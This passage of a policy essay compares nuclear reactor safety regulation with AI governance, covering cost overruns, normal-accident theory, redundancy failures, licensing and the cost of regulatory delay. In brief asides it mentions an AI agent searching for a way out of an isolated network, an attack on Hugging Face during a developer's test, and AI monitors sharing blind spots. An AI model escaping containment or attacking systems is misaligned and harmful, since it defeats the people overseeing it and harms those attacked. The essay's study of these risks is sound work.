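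American construction costs were already rising fast before the 1979 accident, so the rules that followed it can't fully explain the increase. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first one, the reverse of what happens in most manufacturing. MIT News reported that changes in safety regulation were only one of many causes. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as supervising workers. Some of that supervision existed to prove compliance with safety rules, which is one reason nobody has a clear figure for regulation's share of the increase.

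The EPR, a French-designed reactor, took about nine years to build at Taishan in China and seventeen at Flamanville in France. Stricter regulation in France and more experienced builders in China each explain part of the difference. But the French regulator made the owner repair defective welds, and anyone who counts those repairs as a cost of regulation is assuming the plant would have been safe without them.

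The costs that are hardest to justify arise when rules change during construction and builders have to tear out finished work. A regulator can avoid many of these costs by settling the requirements early and reopening them only for a serious hazard. This is harder with AI, because a rule may be out of date before a developer finishes training a model.

### Safeguards that cause accidents

In October 1966, some of the fuel melted in Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit, after a metal plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. The designers had added the plate late, at the urging of the government's safety advisers, as a precaution in case the fuel melted.

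Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had studied Three Mile Island for Kemeny's commission, developed a general theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984). It concerns systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways operators can't foresee or even observe, and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because people have time to fix a problem in one department before it affects others. A reactor has both properties, and Perrow argued that such systems will occasionally have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Every extra valve or alarm adds interactions that operators may not foresee.

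Perrow also thought that these systems need incompatible kinds of management. Operators need freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens, but tight coupling requires strict procedures that everyone follows immediately. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In one of his cases, the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, as a backup, so that the crew could report whether a silent radar meant a Soviet attack or a broken cable. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack, the very error the bomber was there to prevent.

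In a 2004 paper Sagan explained how adding guards at a nuclear site can make it less secure:

- **Each guard is also a possible thief.** If one guard in 1,000 would help to steal nuclear material, the chance of having at least one such guard is 1 percent with 10 guards and 4.9 percent with 50.
- **People rely on each other.** One careful reviewer who catches 80 percent of flaws misses 20 percent. If two reviewers each relax and catch only 55 percent, together they miss 0.45 × 0.45, or just over 20 percent, so the second has added nothing.
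- **People take more risk because they feel protected.** Some of NASA's managers tolerated damage to the shuttle's first O-ring because there was a second one behind it.

Redundancy can also hide faults, because a plant with two pumps runs normally when one is broken. If a backup pump breaks on average once in ten years and staff test it once a year, it will be out of order about 5 percent of the time without anyone knowing. Monthly tests cut that to 0.4 percent.

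A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin was more optimistic. From the mid-1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, all of which seemed to have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest. They called these high-reliability organizations. Their leaders put safety first, staff trained constantly, and several people watched every critical step. On the carriers, officers gave the orders in quiet periods, but when aircraft were landing every minute, whoever knew most about a problem made the decision, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. This is an answer to Perrow's dilemma about management, since the same crew used strict procedures and improvisation at different times.

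Both theories are hard to refute. If a complex organization goes decades without a disaster, Perrow's supporters can say that such accidents are rare. If a highly reliable organization has a disaster, its admirers can say it had stopped being reliable. The evidence is also selective, because Sagan looked for near misses and the Berkeley group picked organizations with good records.

Changes over time are more informative. American reactors remained complex and tightly coupled between 1980 and the late 1990s, yet they tripped far less often, so good management and maintenance clearly reduce ordinary failures. But Frederick Wolf found in 2001 that more complex American oil refineries had more accidental releases. Neither result is strong evidence about the rarest disasters. The most useful evidence would be a count, from near-miss reports, of how often safeguards started or hid problems and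 how often they stopped them.

One AI incident already belongs in the first column, because the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face was itself a kind of safeguard. AI monitors could also cause the kind of trouble Sagan described. If copies of one model do the work and check it, they may have the same blind spots, and employees who know that an AI is reading the logs may stop reading them. A developer could measure this by planting known faults in the logs and counting how many the monitors and employees catch together.

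### How far the comparison with reactors holds

The 43 works in Hatz's review fall into four groups: early nuclear history, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. The works on domestic regulation are the most relevant to reactor safety, and Hatz found them quite optimistic about building on what nuclear regulators and others already do. Some of that optimism may come from how she chose the works. She left out any that discussed the analogy without making recommendations or engaging properly with a nuclear case, and people who think the analogy is worthless are less likely to write the kind of work she included.

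Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The differences affect some safeguards much more than others.

| Difference | What it weakens | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can copy published weights | Recalls, and any check after publication | Checks before publication |
| Many companies adapt or run models | Resident inspectors and liability | Oversight of the few developers that train the largest models |
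| One model has countless uses | A single safety goal, and approval use by use | Independent investigation and protection of the weights |
| Models change within months | Accident statistics and detailed technical rules | Rights of access and short reporting deadlines |
| People misuse models deliberately | Failure probabilities and full publication of incident reports | Security measures and confidential reporting |
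| Nobody fully understands how models fail | Event trees, and safety cases that rely on the model's good behavior | Isolation and limits on what agents can reach |

Copying also makes incident reports more valuable, since a flaw in one copy of a model exists in all of them. But copying is the biggest problem for people who want to control AI chips the way governments control uranium. Hatz notes that even Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favor controls on chips, acknowledge that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

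Speed affects research as well as rules. Earlier works in the review often drew on the discovery of fission and the first uncertain attempts to govern it in the 1940s, while more recent ones tend to draw on later treaties and regulation. Hatz suspects that the most relevant comparison may change faster than scholars can study it.

Nuclear engineers did not always understand their failures either. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed many reactors before anyone knew whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheated core. It relied on distance from towns and on strong containments, which give some protection whatever the cause of an accident. Isolated networks and restricted permissions offer similar protection against failures of AI agents, but they are less dependable than reactor containments because agents may search for a way out, as OpenAI's did.

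### The case for treating AI as ordinary

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because hospitals and factories change slowly however fast the models improve. That would leave time to find and fix problems. The paper recommends putting most defenses against misuse where the harm happens. An email filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that restricting AI to a few licensed companies would make society more fragile, since everyone would depend on the same few systems.

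The attack on Hugging Face complicates both sides' arguments. It happened during a developer's test, before any hospital or factory had adopted the model, so slow adoption would not have prevented it. But Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and analyzed it with an open model after commercial ones refused its requests, which is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor want. Resilience works less well against engineered pathogens because a vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

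Others fear that licensing would protect the companies it is supposed to control. A $20 million license would equal 0.04 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 40 percent for a startup that takes in $50 million. Established companies could also help write the rules, which would make regulatory capture more likely. Some evidence comes from privacy law. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that after the EU's data protection regulation took effect, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the apps that disappeared probably had little value, but a fall of that size in new apps is a real loss.

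Legislators can avoid much of this with thresholds. California and New York fine only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A license that applied only to the most expensive training runs would also spare nearly every startup, though it might discourage companies from growing past the threshold. Legislators could also let the industry regulate itself more. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary programs can reduce AI risks without burdening companies too heavily. The nuclear industry's own inspectors improved many plants, but at Peach Bottom they got results only after the NRC had shut the plant down.

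A 2026 article in Resources, a magazine about environmental and energy policy, answers the skeptics by applying Weitzman's work on climate change to AI. The author doesn't know how likely a catastrophe is but thinks that even a small chance justifies guardrails. The author also notes that AI's dangers could arrive within years instead of decades. This is a good argument for cheap guardrails such as incident reporting but a much weaker one for expensive measures, because the author doesn't say how small the chance could be before they stopped being worth the money.

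### When delay is the larger loss

Waiting can also be the choice that risks a huge loss. American drug regulation has examples of both risks. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies elsewhere. But in 1981, when the agency approved the heart drug timolol for heart attack survivors, Europeans had already been using drugs of this type for years. Officials estimated that timolol could save 7,000 to 10,000 American lives a year.

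Delaying a nuclear reactor can also cause deaths. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, and by WePlanet's figures, coal kills about 24 people per terawatt-hour. If the reactor would have replaced coal, opening it a year late therefore causes about 190 deaths. Suppose the reactor just meets the NRC's benchmark and core damage would kill 10,000 people, which is more than the World Health Organization's estimates for Chernobyl. The expected toll is then one death a year, or 60 over sixty years of operation, so a year's delay would cause about three times as many deaths as making the reactor perfectly safe would prevent. If the deaths from coal are instead based on the lower German estimate of 5,800, the two numbers are about equal. If the reactor would have replaced wind power, the delay causes almost no deaths. These figures exclude the money and land lost in an accident.

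For AI the numbers are guesses, but the same comparison shows how much people would have to believe a safety check reduces the risk to justify it. Suppose that better models would eventually prevent a million deaths a year, and that a check delays this benefit by three months. The delay would lead to 250,000 additional deaths. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the check is justified only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.25 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, a reduction of about 1 in 32,000 is enough.

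A check on one model would usually do much less harm than that, because researchers can keep using the existing models, and clinical trials take years whichever model suggested the drug. A ten-year ban on all new models would be far more likely to delay cures. In this example, the ban would lead to 10 million deaths, so it would be justified only if it lowered the chance of the 100-million-death catastrophe by at least 10 percentage points.
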